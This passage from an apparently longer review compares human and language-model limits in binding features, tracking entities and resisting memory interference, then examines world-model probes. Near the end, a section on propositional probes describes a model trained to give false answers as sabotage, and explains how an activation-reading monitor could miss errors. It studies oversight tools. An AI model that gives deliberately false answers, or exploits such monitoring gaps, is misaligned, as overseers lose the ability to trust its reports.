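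Frankland, Webb and Cohen (2021), in *No Coincidence, George*, argue that this trade-off explains why people can handle only a few items at a time. They built a model of visual memory that associates a code for each location with a code for the color seen there, and stores all the associations in one shared set of connections. Given a location, it settles on the color that fits those connections best. Every new association disturbs the others, and beyond a certain number the model tends to settle on a wrong answer. For a network of *N* units that are each either on or off, the limit is roughly

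> *N* / (2 log₂ *N*)

With 32 units, a network has over four billion possible states but can keep only about three apart at once. With 256 units, it has roughly as many states as there are atoms in the universe but can still keep only about 16 apart. Frankland and colleagues estimated the size of their codes from other research on the brain and color vision. Their model's accuracy fell at three or four items, as people's does, and the model also reproduced the limit on how many things people can count at a glance.

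In a later version of the paper, Frankland, Webb and colleagues describe two ways around the limit. A person can learn special codes for familiar combinations through long practice, but these don't help with combinations the person has never seen. A person can also deal with fewer items at a time, which takes longer.

The limit in this model depends on storing everything in the same connections. A vision-language model avoids that problem because it has separate vectors for its patches, but interference can return when an attention head searches the patches for a target. Suppose a head searches for a green T and adds 3 points for each matching feature. The green T scores 6, while every green L and red T scores 3. After softmax converts the scores into weights, the target gets 83% of the attention if there are four such distractors, but only 29% if there are 49. With conjunctive codes, which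 would match only the combination of green and T, the distractors would score 0 and the target would still get 89% among 49 of them. This would explain why both the number of objects and their shared features matter.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for compositional codes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed it single letters in four colors and four shapes, and measured how similar its vectors were for each pair of combinations. A red T should be more similar to a red L than to a green L if the codes are compositional, and equally different from both if they are conjunctive. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The compositional pattern also fit better in LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and, less clearly, in Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46). In crowded pictures,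 Qwen2.5-VL attended more to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared none, as the explanation predicts.

### Pointing to one object at a time

People avoid interference by attending to objects one after another, and a model can do something similar by writing down each object's coordinates before it answers. Molmo-7B learned to count this way. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its attention moved from object to object as it wrote, especially in layer 19, although its training specified only the text to write, not where to attend. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they substituted the pattern for an object it had already counted, it returned to where it had left off instead of starting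 again from that object. Molmo therefore keeps track of which objects it has counted, perhaps by using the coordinates it has already written.

The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on search and counting. One learned to answer directly, and the other, the pointing version, learned to give each object's coordinates, shape and color first. Both were almost perfect on search pictures with a single target, as in training. With more targets, only the pointing version stayed accurate, although extra targets should make the task easier. The training pictures for counting had at most ten objects. On pictures with 11 to 15, the direct version scored 0%, while the pointing version still did well. When the researchers trained both versions on real photographs, the pointing version again did better on larger numbers, but both had trouble even with numbers included in training.

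The score of 0% exaggerates the difference in binding. A model that has never had to answer with a number above ten may not have learned how. The pointing version also numbers the objects as it lists them, so it can read the total off its own list.

Further tests suggest that the numbered list alone was not enough. The method worked best when each object's coordinates came immediately before its description, and did worse when they came after it or were left out. This fits Assouel and colleagues' account, because the model then has an explicit location just when it needs to look up the color and shape. It may also explain why Campbell and colleagues' models failed even though they were instructed to describe every shape before answering.

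Changing the picture can help too. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* added visual structure to search displays and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on three-dimensional scenes from 0.80 to 0.86. But Claude Opus 4.8's success shows that a model doesn't always need to work through a display in writing. It may still search within its layers, in several steps that Wick could not observe.

### Do people and models fail for the same reason?

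People and the older models both have trouble with crowded displays whose objects share features. This is only weak evidence of a common cause, because almost any system that finds things by comparing features will struggle when the alternatives are similar. Finer details of performance are better evidence, and several of them differ between people and models. The failed searches were misses rather than illusory conjunctions, and the models' effort rose most when the target was present. Wick also asked about displays in which every bar was vertical. People easily notice a tilted bar among vertical ones, so they should also easily see when there isn't one. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 reported a tilted bar in 49 of 100 such displays, while GPT-5.5 made no mistakes.

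The models' errors might instead come from low image resolution, since an encoder that covers a crowded picture with too few patches might blur neighboring objects together. Huang and colleagues found that a 336-pixel CLIP encoder captured 56% of the information about which colors and shapes went together, compared with 48% for a 224-pixel version. For colored objects in natural photographs, the gain was less than one percentage point. Wick tested the resolution explanation by blurring the search displays and found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still located the target. Resolution is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's extra effort in crowded displays, but Wick didn't run the test on the older models that had failed.

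Another of Campbell and colleagues' experiments is ambiguous for this reason. They showed GPT-4v three pairs of objects and asked for all their features. It was right 85% of the time when the pairs were in one picture and 100% when each pair had its own picture. Splitting the picture removes possible sources of interference, but it may also give each object more patches.

Training could matter as much as any limit on processing. Captions seldom list every object in a crowded scene, so training on them does little to make a model keep all the objects distinct. The contrast between DINOv2 and MAE shows how much the training task can affect grouping in encoders of the same type. The encoder may also cause errors in some models, though the repairs in Qwen2-VL show that at least some of that model's errors arise after the encoding stage.

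Unlike these rivals, Frankland and colleagues' explanation predicts that a model that avoids interference without dealing with objects one at a time will have developed more conjunctive codes and become worse at handling new combinations. Campbell and colleagues also expect training on many pictures of this kind to make a model worse at new combinations. The direct version of Qwen2.5-VL did fail on pictures unlike those in its training, but they differed in the number of objects or targets, so this isn't a clean test of the prediction. A better test would be to train an open model to search without pointing, measure whether its codes became more conjunctive, and then test it on colors and shapes that it had seen only in other combinations.

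## Whether limits and errors in text resemble human ones

People and models have similar trouble with crowded pictures, but the details of their mistakes differ. A model that reads text could resemble a person by getting the same share of questions right, making the same kinds of mistakes, or making them for the same reason.

Object-file theory's claim that people keep only a few files open is about a cause, so equal scores for people and models can't show that it holds for models. Two readers could each correctly answer 70% of the questions about where things are at the end of a story, yet make different errors. When wrong, one might name the place where the object used to be, while the other names a place at random. Even if both named the old place, one might have skimmed past the move, while the other read it and then mixed up the two places.

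### Readers and models on the same stories

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, gave 48 people and a range of models short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Mia puts a pen in a box, moves a coin from a drawer to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts it in the box. The question is where the coin is.

The stories had five levels of complexity. At the first level, one object goes into one container, and at the second, the object moves once. The third has two objects and three containers, the fourth has three of each, and the fifth, which only models read, has four of each. People had 40 seconds to read a story and then 15 seconds to read and answer a question. Half of the 36 main questions were open and half offered two choices. Another ten questions, about unrelated stories and details, discouraged people from reading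 only for locations.

From the first level to the fourth, human accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on open questions and from 89.0% to 76.0% on forced choice. Each added level cut the odds of a correct answer by about a third. More complex stories are also longer, so Drożdż and Heilbron tested whether people had forgotten what came early by asking about objects at different points in stories of the same level. An object's position made no significant difference, and complexity still mattered after they accounted for position.

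This is limited evidence about capacity, because objects, containers and moves increase together and any of them could be responsible for the drop in accuracy. Accuracy also fell before the stories reached four objects, the usual estimate of how many things people can track. That might count against a fixed set of four files, but a story with three objects and three containers already has six things to track.

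The researchers gave models a forced choice by comparing the probabilities of two continuations, only one of which had the character pick up the object from the right place. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and it reached the human level at 410 million. Smaller models' accuracy fell as complexity increased, much as people's did. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 lost 18 percentage points, and the 13-billion-parameter version lost 7. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed near 100% at every level of complexity.

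The models did not seem to rely on where things usually are. Their accuracy changed by at most three points when the objects had invented names, such as "pothlard", or were absurd, such as a volcano in a drawer.

People saw the question only after the reading time, so they apparently had to answer from memory, whereas a model could attend to every word of the story. Forty seconds is enough to read some 50 words twice, so haste probably doesn't explain the human errors, though inattention might. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which left 41 people for open questions and 43 for forced choice. That cutoff is sensible for a choice between two answers, but someone who scores 45% on an open question with three or four possible containers may well be tracking some of the objects. The exclusions raise the human average, so if anything they understate the models'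 advantage.

The templates are a bigger problem for the claim about very small models. In several of the published examples, the wrong continuation names a container that the story never mentioned, so a model could reject it without tracking where any object is. In all the published examples, the last sentence that gives a location for the object gives the right one, so a model doesn't need to keep a running record. Open questions leave less room for such shortcuts, and models did worse on them. The instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 65.6%, compared with 75.3% for people, although the model's average included the fifth level. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 93.5%.

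The study compares levels of accuracy and how they change with complexity. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that it does not compare types of error, since a forced choice allows only one type.

### Matching scores without matching errors

A human-like score may not be stable. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people and nine models on the same ten memory tests. The test closest to updating an object file used sentences such as "Alice lives in New York" and, later, "Alice moved to Boston". After every two sentences, the participant was asked where one person lived now. The test ended at the first mistake. The score was the largest number of named people who had a current city when the participant answered correctly, in the best of three attempts.

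People averaged 6.79, but this doesn't mean they had seven object files open. Each question asked about only one person, so someone who remembered four cities could still answer correctly by luck. Six of the models averaged 10, GPT-5.4 averaged 8.84, and Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 6.56, close to the human average. But Qwen3-Next-80B's average rose to 10 when the instructions told it to simulate a human participant, so its lower score did not reflect a real capacity limit.

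The models' errors also differed from people's in a test of memory for digits. People could repeat about seven digits, while all nine models could repeat 20. Some models made mistakes when told to behave like a person with limited memory, but 87% of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. People were also more likely to get a digit wrong right after another wrong one, losing whole stretches of the list, whereas the models changed a digit or two in the middle. Because the models were imitating forgetfulness, these errors are better evidence of how they portray human memory than of any limits of their own.

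*Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) found a similar gap in models with an artificial memory limit. Some combinations of model and settings reproduced the size of human repetition and interference effects, but not which items people forgot.

### One key with many values

In psychology, proactive interference occurs when something a person learned earlier disrupts their memory for something newer, as when an old phone number comes to mind instead of the current one. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested models for it with long lists that gave each of 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", between 3 and 400 values in turn. They mixed updates to different keys together, then asked the model for the latest value of every key.

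Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of values:

> accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* × log₂(values per key)

Each doubling of the number of values therefore lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points, *b*. If a model scores 100% with three values and *b* is 12, it scores 88% with six, 76% with twelve and 16% with 384. Larger models generally declined more slowly. When all the updates to one key came before those to the next, accuracy stayed high up to a certain number of values and then collapsed.

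Longer lists also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed input length. All 46 keys received the same number of updates, and only the number of keys the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it reported two keys, but its accuracy fell below 5% when it reported all 46. Input length can't explain that drop, but the longer answer might, since each value the model writes is another it could confuse with the next one.

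With few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from further back. With the most updates, many were among the earliest values or had never appeared. Telling the model to forget a key's earlier values raised accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Models that had to explain first where the answer would be could say that it was at the end, but did no better at finding it, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem.

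Wang and Sun cite earlier studies in which people get worse at first and then level off, perhaps because they unbind outdated values. But nobody tested people on these lists. Someone who can hold only a few current values in mind would probably fail with 46 keys long before the four-hundredth update. The lists also contain no statement that an old value is gone, so a model has no word like "remove" to prompt a remove tag.

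Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of each key in the same kind of list. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model resisted interference better when asked for the first value. The study again tested no people, but in human experiments with pairs of words, new pairs usually disrupt old ones more than the reverse, though this depends on the procedure.

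Chattaraj and Raj attribute the difference to attention, since every later token can attend to the early ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as good with the latest values as with the first. Out of a possible 188, its summary scores were 170 for the latest values and 178 for the first, whereas o1 scored 22 and 186. The two studies also disagree about invented values, which made up only 0.2% of the later study's errors on the latest value. Another 42.5% of those errors were missing answers, which may have causes other than interference.

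These tests used models from 2025 and earlier. In the StateBench results, leading 2026 models followed replacements well even in long texts, so the steep decline is not a fixed property of transformers.

### N-back tests and the objection about understanding

In an n-back test, letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. The participant therefore has to remember which letter was in which place. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 got much worse as *n* rose from one to three, and interpreted this as a capacity limit like that of humans.

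Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that weak models were doing the wrong task, so they had each model name the earlier letter it was using for the comparison. The table shows how often each model named the correct letter.

| Model | 1 back | 2 back | 3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
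| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen kept naming the letter one place back, whatever the instructions. If a person did that, we would explain the rules again before drawing conclusions about memory. Gemma began the 2-back test correctly but drifted toward 1-back answers as its own mistakes built up in the text. Llama 3.1 70B showed no sign of a limit near three. Its accuracy declined gradually and was still 57% at ten back, or 72% after worked examples of the easier versions.

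This objection weakens the early claim about capacity, but it doesn't explain all n-back errors. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The text always showed correct answers for earlier letters, so a model could not be misled by its own mistakes. In 76 of 90 cases, the model's answers fit the assigned version of the test better than any other version.

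Gong measured performance by how well a model separates matches from non-matches:

> *d′* = *z*(share of matches it accepts) − *z*(share of non-matches it accepts)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A model that accepts 84% of matches and 16% of non-matches has a *d′* of about 2, and a model that can't tell them apart has a *d′* of 0. The median *d′* fell from 2.57 at one back to 0.52 at six back. Errors were concentrated on lures, which are letters that match one in a nearby but wrong place. People are also prone to this error. At two back, the models accepted 79% of lures one place away from the target, but only 4% of other non-matches.

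### Does the same error have the same cause?

A model might respond incorrectly to lures because its attention spreads to neighboring positions, or because other letters interfere with its decision even when it finds the right information. Xiong and colleagues (2026) favored interference in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, and Gong tested the two explanations against each other.

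When the models missed a true match, the most important attention heads had attended elsewhere only 7% to 16% of the time. When the models accepted a lure, the heads had usually attended to it, because they attend to the current letter wherever it occurs. But the models' activations still contained the information needed to reject the lure. In the two-back task, a probe of those activations could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own scores ranked a match above a lure only 63% of the time.

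Gong then changed the activations. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised *d′* by a median of at most 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters the other items were raised it by 0.60, and removing a random portion of the same size had no effect. A simple formula shows why removing competing information should help:

> *d′* = (*S* + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²*D* + *Z*)

*S* is the strength of the correct signal, α is the share of competing information that the experimenter removes, β is the push from lures toward the wrong answer, *D* is the variation due to other letters, and *Z* is all other noise. With invented values of 2 for *S*, −0.5 for β, 3 for *D* and 1 for *Z*, *d′* is 0.75. Removing half of the competing information raises it to 1.32, because both the push toward the wrong answer and the variation due to other letters shrink. The formula predicts that removing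 all of it would help more than removing half, but in the experiment it helped slightly less.

These results resemble theories in which people remember several items but the items compete at recall, and this resemblance is the best evidence so far for a shared cause. But psychologists still dispute the human explanation, and they can't tell from a person's answer alone whether the person retrieved the wrong item or misjudged the right one. Gong also trained small transformers on n-back from scratch. Those with two layers and a suitable position encoding did about equally well at every *n* from one to six. Training for the task can therefore avoid the limit seen in the larger models, which is not built into the architecture.

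### More changes or more things

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested models on entities that change, which the n-back test does not include. The models had to track up to ten changes in three simple scenarios: people in a line swap places, people swap what they are holding, or switches turn lights on and off. The table shows how often Llama 3 70B answered correctly when it was not told to reason first.

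| Number of changes | Places in line | Objects in hands | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 82% | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | 54% | 58% | 90% |
| 5 | 66% | 32% | 88% |
| 10 | 52% | 24% | 68% |
| Always giving the most common answer, after 10 changes | 56% | 43% | 54% |

Each figure comes from about 50 texts, so small differences mean little. The perfect scores with no changes suggest that the model understood the question. It did best with the lights, where only the last relevant switch matters, and worst with swaps, where each change depends on earlier ones. When told to reason in writing, it was right about objects in hands 62% of the time after ten changes. GPT-4o scored 90% or more on all three tests at every length, but its answers grew longer with the number of changes even without such instructions, so it may have been reasoning in writing anyway.

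Models did about as well with five people in line as with three. But with five people, a random question is more likely to be about two whose order has not changed, so tracking more people may still be harder. Rezaee and colleagues designed the tests to be easy for humans but did not try them on humans.

Similarity between items may matter as much as their number. The more facts people learn about a person or place, the harder it becomes to recognize any one of them, which psychologists call the fan effect. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, found a similar pattern in models' uncertainty about what they recalled. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), extra facts mainly made models more inclined to accept false combinations. For example, after reading that the lawyer is in the park and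 the doctor is in the church, a model might accept that the lawyer is in the church. This error resembles an illusory conjunction, but it could also happen without misbinding if the model accepts the sentence because both parts are familiar.

In direct comparisons, models were more prone to interference than people on one test and less prone on another. *CogBattery* (2026) used a text version of the Stroop test, in which a color word conflicts with the color the participant has to name. Models gave the word instead of the color 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people, although the gap was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters. In another test, participants studied a list of related words and then judged whether other related words had been on it. When they weren't warned about these unlisted words, people wrongly accepted 77% of them and models 45%.

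### The comparison so far and a test that would settle more

| Signature | People | Models | Same test for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Accuracy on stories falls before there are four objects | Small models decline too, but 70-billion-parameter models don't | Partly. Drożdż and Heilbron also increased the number of containers and moves |
| Order of mention | No significant effect in short stories | Places in the middle of long lists blur together | **No matched experiment** on long lists |
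| Similarity | Lures and shared features cause errors | Lures and shared facts cause errors | **No matched experiment** that varies the similarity of entities in a story |
| Repeated updates | Interference from old values levels off, according to earlier studies | Accuracy keeps falling in models from 2025 and earlier | **No matched experiment** with many values per key. Wang and colleagues' test with cities comes closest |
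| Type of error | Swaps between items, and lost stretches of a list | Outdated values, neighboring groups, and objects left out after a removal | **No matched experiment** on entity tracking |

One experiment could fill most of these gaps. Each story would follow several people who move from town to town, and no town would appear twice. The researchers would vary the number of people, the number of moves and the similarity of the names separately. People would read one sentence at a time, and another group would keep the whole text in view, as a model does. An open question such as "Where does Alice live now?" would then reveal where a wrong answer came from:

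| Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Alice's old town | Interference from an outdated value |
| Bob's current town | A swap between people |
| Bob's old town | Both mistakes, or a guess from the story |
| A town that is not in the story | A guess from outside the story |

The analysis would have to account for how many towns of each kind there are. With six people who each move three times, the story has 24 towns. Three are Alice's old towns, five are other people's current towns, and 15 are other people's old towns. Someone who picked a town from the story at random would seem to make a swap error about 21% of the time.

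Researchers could test for a shared cause by replacing the other people's towns with their jobs, which would keep the number of people the same but reduce the number of competing answers. If interference between similar facts causes the errors, people and models should both improve. If people can maintain only about four object files at once, their accuracy should still drop when a fifth person appears.

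## What the failures mean for a model's picture of the world

A model that leaves out a pill that is still in its box has made a mistake about the situation in a text. What the mistake reveals depends on what we require of a picture of that situation. Researchers often call such a picture a world model, and they use the term for claims of different strength:

1. *Readable facts.* A probe can recover from the model's activations what is true in the text, such as that the apple is in Box C.
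2. *Facts in use.* Changing the activations that represent the apple's location changes what the model writes about the apple.
3. *One current state.* The facts fit together, so that the apple is in exactly one box, and they change when the text describes a change.

A model can have readable facts that it doesn't use, and it can use facts that don't add up to one current state.

### Beakers

The beaker study that Kim and Schuster criticized was an early attempt to show that models learn about described situations from text alone. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained linear probes on two models, T5 and BART. In T5, the probes recovered the contents of 75.5% of the beakers, but got all seven right only 14.3% of the time. That is about the rate we would expect if errors on different beakers were independent, since 0.755 to the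 seventh power is 0.14. If the probes were reading one consistent state, we might expect more linked errors; for example, a model that missed a pour would be wrong about both beakers involved.

Kim and Schuster's reanalysis casts doubt even on the readable facts, since nearly all the correct readings were for beakers that required no tracking. Assuming that nothing changed would have scored 62.7%. Li and colleagues' probes did better on a text adventure game, where they recovered every fact in 53.8% of situations, compared with 9.7% for assuming no change, but Kim and Schuster found similar problems there.

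Li and colleagues also tested whether the models used these facts. They wrote two texts that began with the same beakers, then drained the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They took the activations at the second beaker's description from the text that drained it and copied them into the model's representation of the other text. The result represented both beakers as empty, which neither text described. If T5 used this information, its next instruction should not pour from or mix either beaker. This was true of 75.4% of its instructions, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

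This is good evidence that the models use the facts they represent, but only for draining a beaker, the easiest kind of change to follow. T5 and BART also differ from most of the models in earlier sections because their encoders let each word draw on later words as well as earlier ones. The vectors at a beaker's first description can therefore reflect what happens to it afterward, which isn't possible in a GPT-style model.

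*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models' predictions and got a less favorable result. It concluded that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

### Othello boards

Board games make it easier to check a model's picture of the world, because the rules determine the exact state of the board after each move. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each new disc flips the lines of opposing discs it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict moves from lists of earlier moves and was never shown a board.

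The researchers trained a separate probe for each square. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), these probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network but only 1.7% of the time on the trained one. The probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes did little better than chance at telling black from white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes could easily tell whether a square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held one of the opponent's. Because the players alternate, a disc that nobody flips switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. The network's code thus describes the disc relative to the current turn, much as the code for "previous character" depends on whom the text is describing.

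To test whether Othello-GPT used the board state decoded by the probe, the researchers changed the model's activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts, the predictions changed to match, and later work produced the same effect by adding a single vector to the activations.

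Smaller versions show why this second test is necessary. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes could read the board state from a model with one layer, but changing the board state they read did not change the model's moves as expected. A model with four layers and one attention head per layer did use the board state.

### Street maps

Facts about the board can be read from Othello-GPT's activations, and the model uses them. It is harder to test whether a model has one current state, because legal next moves can be poor evidence of it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which play continues until the board is full. Suppose the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet almost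 all its moves are legal because columns fill up only near the end of the game.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Two sequences that lead to the same state should allow exactly the same continuations, while two that lead to different states should differ in at least one. For example, if two taxis reach the same corner from different directions and are going to the same place, the possible routes from that corner should be the same for both.

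Three transformers were trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and the third from random walks. Each had to complete routes between places it had not seen paired in training.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same continuations after two routes to one state | Completes the route when 10% of turns are random detours |
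|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

When there were no detours, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over others.

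The test of continuations is strict because the model fails if it makes a single mistake. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one of two routes, and the model failed if it treated any of them as impossible after the other. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the map is wrong. Random errors don't explain the strange map, though. When the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

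The variety of a transformer's training sequences seems to matter more to its picture of the world than whether they come from a game or a city. Experts and taxi drivers repeat similar choices, while random play reaches the same state in many ways. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. When two move orders led to the same board, the first version treated them alike 98% of the time and the second almost never did, even though the usual probe and next-move tests showed little difference between the versions. When the researchers substituted random legal moves 10% of the time, the first version still completed 97% of games legally, compared with 5% for the second.

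Vafa and colleagues also found inconsistencies in language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about whether a further statement could be true. Its answers matched on all the sampled statements only 21% of the time, and the other models' answers did so between 8% and 53% of the time.

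These scores are weaker evidence of an incoherent picture than the maps are. Each comparison used five statements, and a single disagreement counted as a failure. A model that made unrelated mistakes on 10% of its judgments would pass only 37% of the comparisons. GPT-4's score could therefore come from frequent reasoning errors rather than a stable but distorted picture of the world.

### Reading statements from activations

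A list of facts read from a model's activations would be useful even without a complete world model. If the model gave a false answer about a text, we could compare the answer with the list. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that read such facts from Tulu-2-13B, using binding IDs to work out who lives where.

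The reader takes two steps. First, it uses separate probes for names, countries, jobs and foods to search every token. Each probe has one vector for each possible word and chooses the word whose vector best matches the activations, or none if all the matches are weak. Then the reader assigns every country, job and food to the name with the most similar binding mark. If the similarity score for "Peru" is 9 with "Ann" and 2 with "Bob", the output is "Ann lives in Peru". The score for two tokens *s* and *t* is

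> binding similarity = **z**(*s*)ᵀ*M***z**(*t*)

Here **z** is the activation vector at a token, and *M* is a table of weights that keeps the 50 out of 5,120 directions that are most relevant to binding.

To find these directions, Feng and colleagues erased the binding in a text about two people. They moved the two names' binding marks to the midpoint between them and did the same for the countries, so the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. They then calculated which small joint changes to a name and a country would best restore the right answers. This improves on Feng and Steinhardt's earlier method, which measured how one name's mark differs from another's but not how a name's mark corresponds to a country's.

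Swapping two names' values along the 50 directions made the model swap their countries. This worked in texts with three people, although the researchers found the directions using texts with only two. They also found that different expressions for the same person have the same binding marks. These shared marks are closer to an index that follows a person through a text than what earlier experiments found with repeated words, but the evidence comes from plots of example texts.

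Each test text described the country, job and favorite food of two people, which makes six statements. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations as well. The table shows how often all six statements were right, with and without the instruction "Always answer the opposite" at the start of the text.

| Text | Asking the model | Reading the activations | Asking, with the instruction | Reading, with the instruction |
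|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 97% | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish translations | 40% | 26% | 6% | 24% |

One wrong statement is enough to fail this test, so Feng and colleagues also measured overlap:

> overlap = statements in both lists / statements in either list

If the probes get five statements right and one wrong, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. The average overlap was 0.90 for stories and 0.78 for Spanish texts, about as good as asking the model in Spanish. Some errors had nothing to do with binding. For instance, the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts.

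Telling a model to answer the opposite is a fairly easy test, because the model needs the correct fact to reverse it. In a more informative test, Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as someone might do to sabotage it. Its answers then had no overlap with the facts, but the statements from its activations had an overlap of 0.68.

In the third test, the model tended to assign people genders based on their jobs even when the text specified otherwise. The binding similarities were less biased than the answers, but still biased. Checking the answers against the activations may therefore miss this bias, since it can affect both.

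### What a monitor could miss

These texts describe no state changes, which Feng and colleagues leave for future work. In Oh and Demberg's texts about swapped boxes, the original bindings stay in place and the model computes the new arrangement only when it is asked a question. A monitor that read the bindings before the question would show the sock still in Box S, whether or not the model went on to apply the swap correctly.

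The monitor could therefore raise a false alarm about a model that would answer correctly. It could also miss a real error, because the mistake might not occur until the model combines the original sentence with the swap. Reading a later token may not help. Tang and colleagues also tried probing at the full stop after the last change, but their probes did best at the end of the prompt, after the question.

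One solution is to copy the model's current run, add a question such as "Where is the sock?", and read the activations there. This would show what the model would infer if asked, which is useful but not the same as what it has already inferred. The method also covers only questions that someone thinks to ask.

The reader infers the relation from the type of word, so it treats any country as the place where someone lives. If a text said that Ann had left Peru or had never been there, the reader would presumably still output that Ann lives in Peru. In a text about three people, its similarity scores did not clearly separate the second and third, even though swaps between them worked.

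### Writing the state down

A model can avoid some of these problems by writing down the state after each change. Suppose the rabbit is in Box R, the sock in Box S and the toy in Box T. After reading that R and S have swapped contents, the model writes "R: sock, S: rabbit, T: toy". To handle a later swap of S and T, it needs only this line and the new instruction. Each token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers, so it no longer has to trace the whole chain of swaps back through the text in a single pass.

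Rezaee and colleagues measured the benefit of written reasoning with stories in which three people in a line repeatedly swap places. The models had to say whether one person was to the left or right of another, so guessing would be right about half the time. Each cell shows accuracy without written reasoning, then with it.

| Model | After 1 swap | After 5 swaps | After 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
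| GPT-3.5 | 54% → 85% | 45% → 45% | 53% → 47% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67% → 83% | 45% → 57% | 40% → 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% → 86% | 66% → 90% | 52% → 84% |
| GPT-4o | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 96% |

Writing out the steps helped GPT-3.5 and Mixtral with one swap but hardly at all with ten. We would expect this if they often wrote down a wrong state and then worked from it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, will be right 82% of the time after ten steps and 36% of the time after fifty. Llama 3 did about as well after ten swaps as after one, so some of its errors probably had another source, perhaps the final comparison of left and right.

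These models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have published the same comparison for the leading models of 2026. Written reasoning still makes a large difference to some newer models on related tasks, as it did for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on questions about list position.

Kim and Schuster saw a smaller version of this effect. GPT models identified a box's contents more accurately when they listed the contents of all seven boxes than when they reported on only one. The list gave only the final state, so writing down facts may help even when the question doesn't ask for them.

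However, written reasoning does not guarantee consistency. The models that Vafa and colleagues tested reasoned in writing about the seating puzzles and still gave conflicting verdicts. A written state is also useful for monitoring only if the model relies on it. To check this, we could change "R: sock" to "R: toy" in the model's notes and see whether its answer changes too. This form of patching would not require access to activations.

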